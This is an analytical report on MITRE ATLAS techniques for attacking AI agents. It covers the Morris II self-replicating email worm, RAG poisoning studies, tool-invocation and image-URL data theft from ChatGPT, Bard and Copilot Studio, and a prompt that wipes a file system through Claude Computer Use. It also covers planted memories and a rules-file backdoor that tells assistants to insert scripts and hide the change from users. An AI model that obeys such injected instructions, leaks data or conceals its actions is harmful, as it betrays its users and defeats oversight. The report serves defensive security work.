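In these two exercises the planted text stays where the attacker put it, but LLM Prompt Self-Replication (AML.T0061) covers prompts that make a model copy them into its output so that they can reach other models. MITRE's case study for this technique is the Morris II worm, which Cohen and colleagues first described in March 2024 and tested further in a January 2025 version of their paper.

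The worm is an email that opens with an ordinary paragraph, which helps the search find it. Next comes a jailbreak meant to make the model obey the two instructions that follow. One tells the model to copy the whole prompt into its reply, and the other tells it to do something harmful, such as list the contact details in the other retrieved emails. When the victim later writes an email with the assistant's help, the software may retrieve the worm as background, and the model may include both the worm and the private details in the draft. If the victim sends the draft, the recipient's assistant indexes it and the cycle can begin again.

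An earlier version of *Here Comes The AI Worm* also put a self-replicating prompt in an image attachment. That attack targeted software that chooses its next action based on the model's output, so it didn't depend on a search.

#### Getting the worm into the context

Cohen and colleagues took 100 emails from each of 20 employees in a public collection from the American energy company Enron. They put each employee's emails in a separate database. In the main test, they added one email containing the worm to each database and used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to write text.

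The researchers first compared opening paragraphs for the worm's email. When the software retrieved 70% of the mailbox, an opening taken from Wikipedia's article on Enron got the worm into the context 77.1% of the time, and a general greeting did so 19.5% of the time. An email chosen at random would have been there 70% of the time, so the Wikipedia opening did only slightly better than chance and the greeting did much worse. Rates also varied with the embedding model. With 60% of the mailbox retrieved, they ranged from 19.9% to 57.1% across the models for which the paper's text gives figures, all below the 60% expected by chance.

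The main test had 3,000 runs, split equally among writing an email from a subject line, expanding a draft and replying to a message. A run counted as a success only if the software retrieved the worm, the model copied it exactly and the output contained at least one private detail. With 20 emails in the context, about 20% of runs succeeded for replies and expanded drafts. Emails written from a subject line succeeded less often because few subject lines mentioned Enron. Cohen and colleagues concluded that the worm would reach a new assistant about once in five emails.

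That figure is hard to apply elsewhere because the mailboxes were small. The context held 20 emails, about a fifth of each mailbox, so a random email had roughly a 20% chance of being included. In a mailbox of 10,000 emails, that chance would be 0.2%. A real worm would need an opening that matched its victims' correspondence much more closely.

#### Surviving from one assistant to the next

Once the software had retrieved the worm, copying was much more reliable. In simulated chains of 20 employees, the worm kept copying itself and collecting details more than 90% of the time up to the eleventh step. By the twentieth, the rate had fallen to between 40% and 80%, depending on how many emails were in the context. In a comparison of four models with ten emails each, the rate stayed around 100% with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet but dropped to 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models all date from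 2024, so these results are weak evidence about newer ones.

The theft of information was less reliable than the copying. With ten emails in the context, 26% of the email addresses in the output were wrong, and this rose to 37% with 100 emails. A common mistake was to invent an address from a person's name.

#### What the worm could and couldn't do

The Morris II worm adds private details to emails that the victim was already writing to other people. It sends nothing to its author, so the likely harm is embarrassment or a breach of confidentiality. MITRE's case study describes the harm as personal details leaking "to attackers", which goes beyond the paper. MITRE also calls the case a "RAG-Based Attack", but labels the step in which the email enters the database as AI Agent Tool Invocation, not RAG Poisoning. A search of the case studies for the poisoning label would therefore miss Morris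 II.

Cohen and colleagues call the worm "zero-click". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that the term means only that the victim doesn't have to follow a link or open an attachment. The assistant still has to index, retrieve and process the message, and the study stresses that the experiment showed the worm was feasible, not that it had spread on public email systems. A person who read the draft before sending it would also have a good chance of noticing the attack. Cohen and colleagues accept that an attacker could make the prompt invisible but the stolen details would still show.

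The basic method has worked on later systems. *Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) reproduced the attack on Falcon3, an open model released in December 2024. *AgentWorm* (March 2026) reported a self-replicating attack on a widely used agent system, with a success rate of 63% across five models. Running the agent in the system's built-in sandbox stopped the worm completely, but few of the publicly visible installations had turned the sandbox on.

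Cohen and colleagues also built a detector that measures how closely a draft resembles the emails the model has just read. This works because a worm has to copy itself to spread. The detector caught every worm in the main test and gave a false alarm for about one ordinary draft in 66. It was less accurate on a different collection of emails, and the researchers didn't test it against an attacker who knew how it worked.

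### Success rates in research on RAG poisoning

Academic experiments usually take a set of questions, choose a wrong answer to each and plant texts to support it. *ShieldRAG* (2026) defines the attack success rate as the share of questions for which the assistant then supports the attacker's answer. This is stricter than counting any mistake, but the attacker knows the questions in advance, which may not be the case in practice.

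PoisonedRAG, the experiment that later work most often builds on, planted five passages for each target question. In one version, the attacker couldn't see inside the search system and put the target question at the start of each passage, much as Zenity did with its email. A thesis on building regulations, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026), summarises the results as high success rates on several benchmarks. When the system retrieves five passages (*k* = 5), the planted ones can fill the whole context, leaving the model no genuine passage to compare them with.

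The thesis also describes a 2026 reproduction in which success fell as the collection grew from tens of documents to more than a thousand. This fits the concern about Morris II's small mailboxes. A larger collection is more likely to contain legitimate passages that outrank the planted ones, but a company may still have only one document on a given supplier. The number of documents that answer the target question probably matters more than the total.

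A 2025 study that the thesis cites tested software closer to what companies use. Researchers planted ordinary-looking reference material in applications built with existing frameworks, and this led to harmful answers in most attempts across five open models. Such text is hard to filter because it contains no obvious command.

Researchers have also reduced the number of texts an attack needs. *ToxicRAG* (2026) plants one document for each question, so the model will usually see genuine passages beside it. The document states that the accepted answer has changed and that several sources agree on the new one, which gives the model a reason to discount the genuine passages as out of date. If a draft fails, the attacker revises it and tries again. The experiments covered three sets of questions, four models and four search systems, so the method is less likely to depend on a quirk of one product.

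*PIDP-Attack* (2026) does not require the attacker to know the user's question in advance. It plants a few general-purpose passages in the database and adds a short text to whatever the user asks. The attacker must therefore be able to alter users' questions as well as the database, and someone with that much control may have easier ways to do harm.

These results are hard to turn into a risk estimate for a particular company. *Confundo* (2026) argues that earlier methods fail to capture the true risk under realistic conditions, partly because real attackers may want something other than one preset wrong answer. Companies also differ in how easily an outsider can add a document. *ShieldRAG* assumes that the attacker can add documents and understands how the system works, which is reasonable for a public wiki or an inbox but less so for a set of policies that two people maintain.

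Controlling what enters the index is therefore one of the more promising defences. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* covers systems that track where each document came from, limit the influence of a passage after retrieval, or check who may see it. Cohen and colleagues suggest indexing only emails from known senders, or only those the user wrote or answered. Either rule would probably have kept Zenity's email out of Copilot's index, unless the attacker had first taken over a real supplier's account. But the assistant would also miss genuine messages from new customers and suppliers, which are the ones some employees most need help with.

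## Misuse of plugins and agent tools

An attacker who gets text into an assistant's context can influence its answers. If the assistant also has tools, the attacker may be able to make it send emails, look up customers or delete files. ATLAS has a general entry for this, AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053), and narrower entries for particular effects.

| Entry | Created | Maturity | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
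| AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053) | 25 October 2023 | Demonstrated | The agent calls a tool for the attacker |
| LLM Response Rendering (AML.T0077) | 15 April 2025 | Demonstrated | An image in the answer carries private data to the attacker |
| Data from AI Services (AML.T0085) | 30 September 2025 | Demonstrated | The agent collects internal data |
| Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086) | 30 September 2025 | Realized | A tool sends data out |
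| AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting (AML.T0098) | 25 November 2025 | Demonstrated | The agent finds passwords and keys |
| AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (AML.T0099) | 25 November 2025 | Feasible | A tool returns text that the attacker planted |
| Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0101) | 25 November 2025 | Realized | A tool deletes data |

### From "plugin compromise" to "tool invocation"

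MITRE called AML.T0053 "LLM Plugin Compromise" until September 2025, when it replaced "plugin" with "tool" and "compromise" with "invocation". The first change followed the industry's vocabulary, but the second altered the meaning. Compromising a plugin means breaking into it or altering it, while invoking a tool means calling it, which an agent does constantly in normal use. The new name reflects the fact that the tool is often sound and the attacker misuses the agent's right to call it.

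The old name had never fitted the evidence well. In a May 2023 exercise on ChatGPT, a planted prompt made the model call a travel plugin unrelated to the user's request. The researcher hadn't altered any plugin, but MITRE listed the case in its 2023 announcement as "ChatGPT Plugin Privacy Leak". In its current account of Zenity's 2024 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, MITRE still says the researchers compromised a search plugin, although they only told Copilot to use one search result and ignore the rest.

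Who has to fix the problem depends on whether the plugin itself is faulty. If it is, its developer can patch it. A sound plugin has no flaw in its code to patch or for a security scan to find, so the operator has to change what the agent may call and under what conditions.

Some tools are faulty, though. MathGPT ran whatever code its model wrote, and the search tool in Microsoft's Semantic Kernel ran part of its input as code. In an exercise that MITRE added to ATLAS in March 2026, academic researchers found 20 flaws that let attackers run code in 11 frameworks for building applications on language models. The renamed entry also covers these cases, and MITRE applies it to MathGPT.

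The current description also covers calls to programs that aren't on the agent's tool list. An agent can open a specially formed link that starts another application on the device, possibly without the usual confirmation request. In SafeBreach's 2025 exercise on Gemini, a calendar invitation led the assistant to start Zoom on the victim's device and stream video to a meeting the attacker controlled. An operator who checks only the tool list may therefore underestimate what an agent can do.

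### The confused deputy problem

Security engineers know this pattern as the confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a program into using its authority on their behalf. The programmer Norm Hardy named it in a 1988 article about a compiler on a shared computer. The compiler could write to a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records, which users had no right to change. When one user gave the name of the billing file as the place to save some output, the compiler overwrote the bills. The system had checked that the compiler could write to the file, but not whether the user could.

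An agent is a deputy in the same sense, because it acts with permissions that a user or operator has given it. In Cato Networks' exercise on Jira, the server released the other customers' tickets because the support engineer's assistant had permission to read them. The request had come from a stranger, but the server could not detect that.

Ordinary software can solve Hardy's problem fairly cleanly by requiring users to supply their own permission along with the file name. A request for the billing file then fails because the user has no such permission. This works when software can track who supplied each part of a request. But an agent's context mixes the user's request with the emails and web pages it has read, and any of this text may influence a tool call. The agent therefore can't reliably tell the tool whose instructions the call reflects.

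MITRE recommends that a tool shared by several agents run with the identity and restrictions of the agent calling it (AML.M0028). This prevents an agent with few permissions from using the tool's broader ones, but an attacker can still misuse the tool by persuading an agent that has the necessary permissions.

### Leaks through rendered images: ChatGPT and Google Bard

In LLM Response Rendering, an attacker can steal private data without a tool. The attacker gets the model to include an image in its answer. The image's web address points to the attacker's server and has the private data added after the file name. When the chat software loads the image, it sends the full address, including the data, to that server, without the user clicking on anything.

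The 2023 exercise on ChatGPT, by the researcher behind Embrace the Red, worked as follows:

1. The researcher wrote a prompt that told ChatGPT to include such an image, with the user's conversation in its address.
2. The researcher put the prompt on a web page.
3. A user asked ChatGPT something that made it fetch the page through WebPilot, a plugin for reading websites.
4. ChatGPT followed the prompt and included the image in its answer.
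5. The chat software loaded the image and sent the conversation to the researcher's server.

The researcher also showed that text fetched by WebPilot could make ChatGPT call the travel company Expedia's plugin. The original write-up calls this "cross plugin request forgery", after an older attack in which one website makes a visitor's browser send requests to another. MITRE applies the tool invocation label only to the Expedia call, which it classes as privilege escalation, not to the theft of the conversation.

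MITRE records no response from OpenAI, though by Rehberger's account the company had declined to fix the leak.

In the Google Bard exercise, also from November 2023, the researcher had to get past an extra defence. Bard's content security policy, a list of places from which the page could load content, should have blocked images from an attacker's server. But the policy allowed addresses owned by Google, and anyone can host a small program on one of these through the Apps Script service. The researcher wrote one that saved whatever it received to a Google document.

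The researcher then put the prompt in a document and shared it with the target. Bard could read the target's documents through its extensions, and it found the prompt when the target asked something that brought up that document. Bard put the conversation into an image address, and the page loaded the image because the address belonged to Google.

Google has fixed the problem. MITRE notes that the policy didn't change and that Bard could still display images. It suggests that Google may have begun filtering data out of image addresses. This would be better than removing one address from the list, since Google hosts other people's programs and documents on many of its addresses.

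Researchers later found similar gaps. In the 2025 EchoLeak exercise, Aim's researchers bypassed Microsoft 365 Copilot's link removal and content security policy. Microsoft has fixed the flaw, and there is no evidence that real attackers used it. OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from building web addresses that contained private data, but in September 2025 the security company Radware got around this by giving ChatGPT a list of ready-made addresses, each standing for one character. ChatGPT then spelled out the data by opening them in the right order. The control still made the theft slower and easier to notice, since a 40-character key would take 40 requests.

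Someone other than the user can also load the answer. In August 2025, researchers at Cybernews, a news site, asked Lenovo's customer service chatbot about a product and got it to include malicious web code in its reply. They then asked for a human support agent. When the agent opened the conversation, the code ran in the agent's browser and sent the researchers data from the session cookie, which can let someone into an account without a password. Lenovo acknowledged the problem and said it had taken corrective action.

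Limiting an agent's tools doesn't prevent this kind of leak, because the chat software sends the data. The operator has to restrict which images and web code the software will load, which also blocks some legitimate images and formatting.

### Collecting data and sending it out: Copilot Studio

An attacker who controls an agent can use it to search a company's internal data. MITRE divides this technique, Data from AI Services, into data the agent gets from a RAG database (AML.T0085.000) and data it gets through other tools (AML.T0085.001). A RAG database may contain most of an organisation's internal documents. Some agents can also read sources that their users can't, so the attacker may get more than any one employee could have disclosed.

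In AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting, an attacker uses an agent's tools to search for passwords and keys. The agent may look in shared drives, code repositories, email, Slack or a notes application. In RAG Credential Harvesting, the attacker searches the retrieval index instead. Removing passwords from documents before indexing them doesn't stop a tool from reading them in the original files. The company has to remove the passwords from those files or block the tool's access to them.

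In a June 2025 exercise, Zenity researchers stole private customer data through a customer service agent built with Copilot Studio. They first learned from the agent's replies what it could reach, then wrote a prompt that made it collect the data from its RAG database and the company's customer records system. The agent sent them the data with its email tool.

These steps were close to the agent's normal work of looking up customers and emailing their details to a consultant. Someone monitoring only which tools it called would have seen little unusual. The amount of data and the recipient were different, so a useful log has to include both.

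Microsoft quickly acknowledged the problem and fixed it, though MITRE doesn't describe the repair. Zenity had chosen the target's permissions, so the exercise shows what Copilot Studio allowed but not how many companies had set up agents this way.

Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation covers the last step, in which the attacker uses the agent's tools to get the data out. The attacker may use any tool that can write data, including one that edits a document, updates a customer record or generates an image, as long as they can read the result. The Jira researchers could read the stolen tickets because they appeared in a reply to the researchers' own ticket.

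MITRE has widened this entry since it first appeared. In the version Zenity published when it announced the entries, attackers use prompts to make an agent's tool send out data. The current version also covers malicious tools, which may explain why this entry has a higher maturity rating than AML.T0053. The "realized" rating is probably based on a September 2025 incident in which a fake tool for the email service Postmark secretly copied users' messages to its author. If so, the rating isn't evidence that criminals have tricked a company's agent into misusing a legitimate tool.

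### Destroying data: Claude Computer Use and Amazon Q

In October 2024, HiddenLayer tested Claude Computer Use, which had a tool for running shell commands, and showed that a prompt injection could destroy data as well as steal it.

When a user asked Claude to work with the researchers' PDF, Claude used this tool to run the PDF's disguised command, which was written to delete the machine's entire file system. The tool worked as designed. MITRE records no response from Anthropic and doesn't report how often the attack worked. The test is also two years old, so it is weak evidence of how current versions of Claude would respond.

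MITRE rates data destruction through an agent's tools as realized, probably because of an incident involving Amazon Q, an AI assistant. On 13 July 2025 someone used an access token with excessive permissions to add malicious code to Amazon Q's extension for a popular code editor. The code was meant to start an agent on the user's machine and have it delete files and cloud resources without asking for approval. Amazon released the altered version on 17 July, identified the problem on 23 July and had replaced the version by 25 July.

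A mistake in the code stopped it from running, and Amazon said that no customer's systems were affected. The "realized" rating therefore appears to be based on a real attempt that destroyed nothing. The attacker also supplied the agent's instructions from the start, rather than misleading an agent already working on another task. MITRE's lower rating for AML.T0053 may therefore be reasonable, even though both of the higher-rated entries involve tool calls.

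### Poisoning the data that a tool reads

In AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning, an attacker plants text in a document store, database or other source, and a tool that is working correctly returns it to the agent. As in RAG poisoning, the text may be false information or a prompt injection. The two techniques overlap because MITRE includes search indexes among the sources, but AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning also covers tools that fetch a record directly, such as one that reads today's calendar.

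MITRE rates the entry as feasible, the lowest level, but two exercises seem to fit its description. In the Jira exercise, an assistant read a planted ticket through a tool, and SafeBreach's exercise used planted calendar titles. MITRE allows more than one label for content that arrives through a public-facing application, so the low rating probably reflects how MITRE labelled these cases more than doubt that the technique works on real products.

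A malicious tool that returns harmful text belongs under a separate entry for poisoned tools. A sound tool may return the same words if someone has planted them in a source it reads, so an investigator has to find out where they came from. Removing a malicious tool solves the problem, but if the tool is sound, the planted text stays in the source and any other tool that reads it can still return it.

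### Least privilege

MITRE added mitigations for agents' tools in October 2025 and two more on 25 November. Human approval is the only one of these mitigations for which it mentions a drawback.

Three of the October mitigations apply the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the permissions its task requires:

- AML.M0026 is for agents that serve several people or have more access than an ordinary user.
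- AML.M0027 is for an agent that represents one user. It should never have a permission that the user lacks, and the company should shut it down when nobody needs it any more.
- AML.M0028 is for tools that several agents share. The operator can set the limits in an MCP server or in the tool's own configuration.

For privileged agents, MITRE suggests access rules based on roles or attributes. A role-based rule might allow every customer service agent to read customer records. An attribute-based rule could allow it to read only the records of the customer whose request it is handling. With the second rule, Zenity's researchers could have obtained at most the records of the customer they claimed to be. The rule would need a reliable way to identify customers, because senders' addresses can be forged.

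A single-user agent that stays within its user's permissions can still do a lot of damage, because most employees can read thousands of documents and email anyone. The limit has to depend on the task. An assistant that is summarising a document doesn't need to send email, even if its user often does.

Setting permissions for each task takes work and must be repeated whenever the task changes. An agent with narrow permissions also fails more often at unforeseen but legitimate requests. Operators are therefore tempted to grant broad access at the start and reduce it later. In the January 2026 exercise on ClawdBot's exposed control panels, at least one copy let the researcher run commands with full administrator rights inside its container, the isolated environment it ran in.

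### Human approval

MITRE recommends that a person approve an agent's actions before it takes them (AML.M0029). Another AI system may help check an action, but a person should make the final decision. Minor, repetitive tasks may need little oversight, while the most serious actions may need approval from several people in different organisations.

Requiring user approval for commands can stop an attack after the model has accepted injected instructions. In June 2025 the security company Backslash built a web-reading tool for the coding assistant Cursor and pointed it at a page with a hidden prompt. The prompt told Cursor to run a command that would send the user's configuration files, including credentials, to the attacker. Cursor asked the user before running the command. MITRE notes that this step could have stopped the theft. Backslash didn't measure how many users would have refused.

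If an agent handles 200 requests a day and a person spends 30 seconds reviewing each, the reviews take 100 minutes a day. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, the person sees one about every 50 working days, and few people would still be reading carefully after approving nearly 10,000 harmless requests in between.

Requesting approval only for risky actions reduces both problems, but each request has to show what the action will do. An approver needs to see the recipient of an email and the data in it, not just the name of the email tool.

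### Limits on tools once untrusted data is in context

MITRE advises restricting an agent's tools once it has read untrusted data (AML.M0030). This comes closer than least privilege to solving the confused deputy problem, because it limits the agent's authority when someone else may be influencing it.

The rule barely restricts an assistant that mostly works on its owner's files and occasionally opens a web page. It is much harder to apply to a customer service agent, since every task begins with a stranger's email. If applied strictly, the rule would leave the agent unable to do anything without help, but loosening it would mean exempting the tools an attacker wants to use.

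One way round this is to have a model without tools read the email and fill in a form. A second agent, which never sees the email, then acts on the form. If the form contains only a customer number and a choice from ten subjects, it has almost no room for an instruction. MITRE recommends something similar in AML.M0033, under which software outside the agent checks that inputs and outputs follow a set format. But the second agent can't respond to anything the form leaves out, and companies use language models for this work in large part because they can understand unusual requests.

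The operator also has to decide which data is untrusted. A rule that covers only data from outside the company is simple, but it misses a supplier's file that a colleague has uploaded. Treating every document as untrusted would cover that file, but the limits would then apply almost all the time. An attacker may also be able to wait until a limit ends, if it ends too soon, as the delayed instructions to Gemini showed.

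### Segmentation and validation

Segmentation (AML.M0032) is meant to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The operator puts boundaries around tools and data sources, for example by running code in a sandbox with restricted access to the network and the rest of the computer. MITRE advises rebuilding the sandbox from a clean copy before each run so that an attacker's changes don't survive. It also suggests limiting how often an agent can call its tools. A limit of ten web requests per conversation would have reduced the character-by-character theft Radware demonstrated to ten characters.

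Some measured evidence supports sandboxes, since one completely stopped the self-replicating attack in the *AgentWorm* study. But that was one attack on one agent system, and a sandbox wouldn't stop an agent from emailing data it has permission to read and send.

A boundary also has to cover every tool. In Microsoft's 2026 exercise on Claude Code, typed commands ran in a sandbox with secret keys removed, but the file-reading tool that exposed the key ran outside it. In another exercise that year, the security company DepthFirst stole access to OpenClaw's control panel, then changed its settings to turn off user confirmation and run commands outside the container. Approval and segmentation both failed because the attacker could change the settings that controlled them.

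The main drawback of segmentation is inconvenience. An agent without network access can't look things up, and one that starts from a clean copy loses whatever software it installed last time.

Validation (AML.M0033) can detect injections in inputs and stolen data in outputs. Like other guardrails, it can miss disguised text and block legitimate messages.

### How the defences would have applied to the four cases

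The table gives the probable effect of each defence on the exercises above.

| Exercise | Least privilege | Human approval | Tool limits after untrusted data | Segmentation or validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT plugins, 2023 | No effect on the theft, since the conversation was already in the context | Could stop the call to Expedia but not the image | Could stop the call to Expedia but not the image | Could stop it by removing the image before display |
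| Google Bard, 2023 | Could keep the prompt out, but only by taking away access to shared documents | Little effect, since loading the image needed no tool call | Little effect, for the same reason | Could stop it by filtering data out of image addresses |
| Copilot Studio, 2025 | Could stop it if the agent could email only the company's consultants | Could stop it if someone checked each recipient | Could stop it, but would also halt the agent's normal work | Could stop it if a filter recognised customer data going to an outsider |
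| Claude Computer Use, 2024 | Could reduce the damage by denying administrator rights | Could stop it if the user questioned a disguised command | Could stop it, since the PDF was untrusted | Could confine the damage to a disposable machine |

The most practical defence against the three thefts was to control where data could go. A company usually knows which addresses its customer service agent needs to email, and chat software rarely needs to load pictures from arbitrary servers, so both can be restricted without relying on the model to recognise an attack. Restricting destinations is harder for a general assistant whose user writes to new people every day, and it wouldn't have protected the files on the computer that Claude was operating.

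## Tampering with an agent's memory, conversation and configuration

An injected prompt usually loses its effect when the conversation ends, because the next conversation starts with a fresh context. To influence an agent for longer, an attacker has to change something the agent will read again, such as its saved memory or settings. ATLAS has three entries for making or hiding such changes and two for reading an agent's settings. MITRE rates all five as demonstrated.

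| Entry | Created | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Context Poisoning (AML.T0080) | 30 September 2025 | Plants text in saved memory (AML.T0080.000) or in a conversation (AML.T0080.001) |
| Modify AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0081) | 30 September 2025 | Changes the agent's instructions, data sources, tools or security settings |
| Credentials from AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0083) | 30 September 2025 | Reads passwords and keys in the agent's settings |
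| Discover AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0084) | 30 September 2025 | Finds out what data, tools and triggers the agent has |
| Manipulate User LLM Chat History (AML.T0092) | 27 October 2025 | Edits or deletes messages to hide an attack |

### What an agent keeps

An attacker's text can persist across answers in the current conversation (often called a thread), in saved memory or in configuration files. The table shows the usual arrangement, though details vary by product.

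| | Thread | Saved memory | Configuration files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can write to it | The user, other people in a shared channel, and anyone whose text the agent reads during the conversation | The model, when a user or an injected prompt tells it to remember something; the user, through a settings page | The user, an administrator, contributors to a shared project, and sometimes the agent itself |
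| When the model reads it | Before every answer in that thread | In later conversations, in whole or in part | Usually whenever the agent starts |
| How long a change lasts | Until the thread ends or the text no longer fits in the context | Until someone deletes it or it expires | Until someone restores the file |
| How to remove it | Start a new thread | Delete the memory itself | Restore a clean copy everywhere the altered one has spread |

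Deleting a ChatGPT conversation doesn't delete the memories saved from it, according to OpenAI, as quoted in Masterhacks' Spanish-language news post *Vulnerabilidad de ChatGPT en macOS*. A user who deletes a suspicious chat may therefore keep the planted memory and lose the only record of where it came from.

Changes to configuration files have the widest reach. According to MITRE, they outlast any single agent and affect every agent that shares the files, including agents started after the attack.

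### One injected answer or a lasting change

One way to tell a single bad answer from a lasting change is to remove the malicious text from its source, start a new conversation and ask the same question. If the bad answer returns, the attacker has probably changed something the agent keeps. Removing the source matters because a planted document in a search index can also cause the same wrong answer day after day, without changing the agent. Deleting the document solves that problem but does not remove a memory the agent has already saved.

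By this test, a poisoned thread is not a lasting change, since a new conversation clears it. MITRE still classes it as persistence because a thread can span several sessions and models can now take in longer contexts, which keeps old text in use for longer. A thread may also have several users. In a Slack channel, for example, one malicious message can affect how an agent later responds to everyone there.

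Thread poisoning is hard to distinguish from ordinary prompt injection, because injected text nearly always stays in the context for a while. In the 2024 exercise on Gemini, an email took effect one turn after Gemini read it, which was possible only because the email was still in the thread. MITRE labels that case delayed execution, not thread poisoning. The thread poisoning label is most useful when the attacker wants to change how the agent behaves for the rest of the conversation rather than trigger one action.

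### False memories in ChatGPT

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's memory in February 2024, by the account in The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024). ChatGPT saves a memory by calling a tool, normally because the user has asked it to remember something. An injected prompt can make the same request. MITRE's case study describes how a researcher did this:

1. The researcher wrote a prompt asking ChatGPT to save a list of false facts.
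2. The researcher hid the prompt in the header of a Google document, in tiny letters the same colour as the background, and shared the document with the victim.
3. The victim asked ChatGPT about something in the document. ChatGPT read the document through its connection to the victim's files and followed the prompt.
4. The chat window showed that ChatGPT had updated its memory, but ChatGPT hadn't asked the victim to approve the change.
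5. Later conversations used the false facts.

The document also stayed where it was, so it could do the same to anyone else who had access to it.

MITRE dates the exercise to February 2024. The researcher, Johann Rehberger, writes in Embrace the Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* that he sent his report to OpenAI in May. OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security concern, in effect treating the false memories as bad model output. That description is defensible for one wrong answer but fits less well when a stranger's document has changed what a user's account stores.

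#### From false facts to continuous theft

In June 2024 Rehberger sent OpenAI a more serious demonstration, which combined a planted memory with the image leak he had first reported in April 2023. OpenAI had partly fixed that leak in December 2023 by checking whether a web address was safe before ChatGPT displayed an image from it. But the check ran in the user's app, and at first only the web version included it. The iPhone app remained vulnerable, and the Mac and Android apps came out in 2024 with the same weakness.

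After one visit to a malicious website planted the memory, ChatGPT's Mac app sent the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies to Rehberger's server in every new conversation. The image that carried the data could be invisible. Rehberger adds that an attacker could technically use the same channel to send ChatGPT new instructions.

TechSpot reported that OpenAI's developers responded this time. They fixed the Mac app in September 2024. The Hacker News reported that OpenAI extended memory to its free and paid plans the same month. The fix stopped the app from sending data to an attacker, but Embrace the Red warned that a website or document could still make ChatGPT save whatever memories the attacker chose. Stopping the data theft was probably more urgent, but a false memory can do harm even when no data leaves the app.

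Rehberger doesn't give a success rate. The original prompt stopped working in July 2024, before the fix, and he had to find another. OpenAI may have been making such prompts harder to write, though one researcher still wrote a working one within about two months.

#### Radware's version a year later

In September 2025, a year after that repair, researchers at the security company Radware planted memories in ChatGPT again. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes putting legitimate-looking instructions in a file. When the victim shared the file with ChatGPT, it saved the instructions to memory and from then on carried out the attacker's task before answering any question.

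MITRE describes two of the instructions planted in ChatGPT's memory. One was to retain sensitive information from future conversations. The other was to find a particular email from the attacker and follow the instructions in it. The second lets the attacker put the harmful part in the email, where someone reviewing the saved memories wouldn't see it.

### Companies that plant preferences

Microsoft (2026) reported in February that ordinary companies were using the same method for marketing. Its researchers spent 60 days reviewing links to AI assistants in email traffic. They found that 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services, had used about 50 different prompts to try to make an assistant remember the company favourably.

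Most of the prompts were behind a "Summarize with AI" button on a web page. The button is a link that opens the user's assistant with a message already filled in. The message contains a request for a summary, followed by an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to cite it in future. The most aggressive prompts also included a paragraph of advertising copy, and one of the prompts came from a security vendor.

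Companies don't need any skill to do this. Microsoft traced the trend to free tools, including a software package called CiteMET and several website plugins, which their makers advertise as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

These attempts are valuable evidence because they targeted real users, whereas researchers stage most of the attacks in this field. However, Microsoft counted the attempts without measuring how many worked. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviours people had reported in its own Copilot no longer occurred. Its most alarming examples, such as a finance chief who signs a contract worth millions on a biased recommendation, are hypothetical. The true number of companies is probably higher than 31, because a survey of email traffic misses buttons that nobody has emailed.

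Even a weak effect can matter if the assistant reads the memory often. Suppose that a prompt has a 5% chance of getting into memory, and that once there it has a 10% chance of changing each relevant answer. For a user who asks 20 relevant questions, the chance of at least one biased answer is

0.05 × (1 − 0.9²⁰) ≈ 4.4%

The same prompt would have a 0.5% chance if it could influence only one answer. The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes the answers are independent, which may be wrong if a model that ignores a memory once tends to keep ignoring it.

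Microsoft classifies these prompts under ATLAS's memory entry, AML.T0080.000. The July 2026 edition of ATLAS still rates that entry as demonstrated and has no case study of the practice. One reason may be that the top rating requires "a threat actor", whereas Microsoft stresses that every company it found was a legitimate business. But the companies used the same method a criminal would to change what people's assistants stored, without clearly telling the users. A security team that looks only at techniques with the top rating would miss this one, although its own employees may well have clicked such a button.

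### Why a harmful memory can read like a preference

Assistants have a memory so that people can save preferences, including whom to trust. A loyal customer of a supplier called Harlow might ask an assistant to remember that Harlow is reliable, and Harlow's website might plant the same sentence in the assistant's memory. A filter that examines only the text can't tell which memory the user wanted to save, because the two are identical.

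An attacker can make even an instruction to send every message to an unknown server sound routine. In HiddenLayer's February 2026 exercise on OpenClaw, a script added text to a file that the agent loaded into its system prompt. The text, written in the first person as if by the user, said that the user kept a to-do list on a custom server and that the agent should fetch the latest tasks and carry them out whenever the user said hello. It added that the agent didn't need to give details, because the user had written the tasks and knew what they were. The server belonged to the researchers, so they could give the agent new orders every time its owner greeted it.

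Microsoft suggests that security teams search links to AI assistants for words such as "remember", "trusted source" or "in future conversations". This should work reasonably well against companies that copy their prompts from the same few tools. It will also flag some legitimate links, since people have good reasons to ask an assistant to cite its sources. A company that knows about the search can avoid it by using other words.

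### Modified configuration: the Rules File Backdoor

An attacker who changes an agent's configuration can rewrite its system prompt, replace its sources of information, redirect its tools or turn off its security controls. MITRE specifically mentions controls that require a person to approve risky actions. In its exercise on OpenClaw, DepthFirst turned off such a control using a link that the victim only had to click once.

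The main exercise from the period when this catalogue was growing is the Rules File Backdoor, which the security company Pillar Security published on 18 March 2025. A rules file is a text file in a software project that sets the conventions a coding assistant should follow. Developers share these files on GitHub and on sites such as cursor.directory, with little checking.

Pillar Security's researchers made a rules file for Cursor and GitHub Copilot whose visible text told the assistant to follow good practice for web pages. Invisible characters in the same file contained three further instructions:

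- Decode the hidden text and do what it says.
- Add a script from an outside website to the end of every web page. The text called this a security script that company policy required.
- Don't mention the change in replies to the user.

An assistant that followed these instructions would put the attacker's script into the developer's product, where it would run in users' browsers. The assistant would not mention the script, so neither the conversation nor the assistant's logs would contain a warning.

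The exercise showed that the assistants followed a poisoned file, but not how far such a file would spread. MITRE describes developers downloading the new version, but says only that the researchers "could have" uploaded the file to public communities, so the download seems to be part of the scenario.

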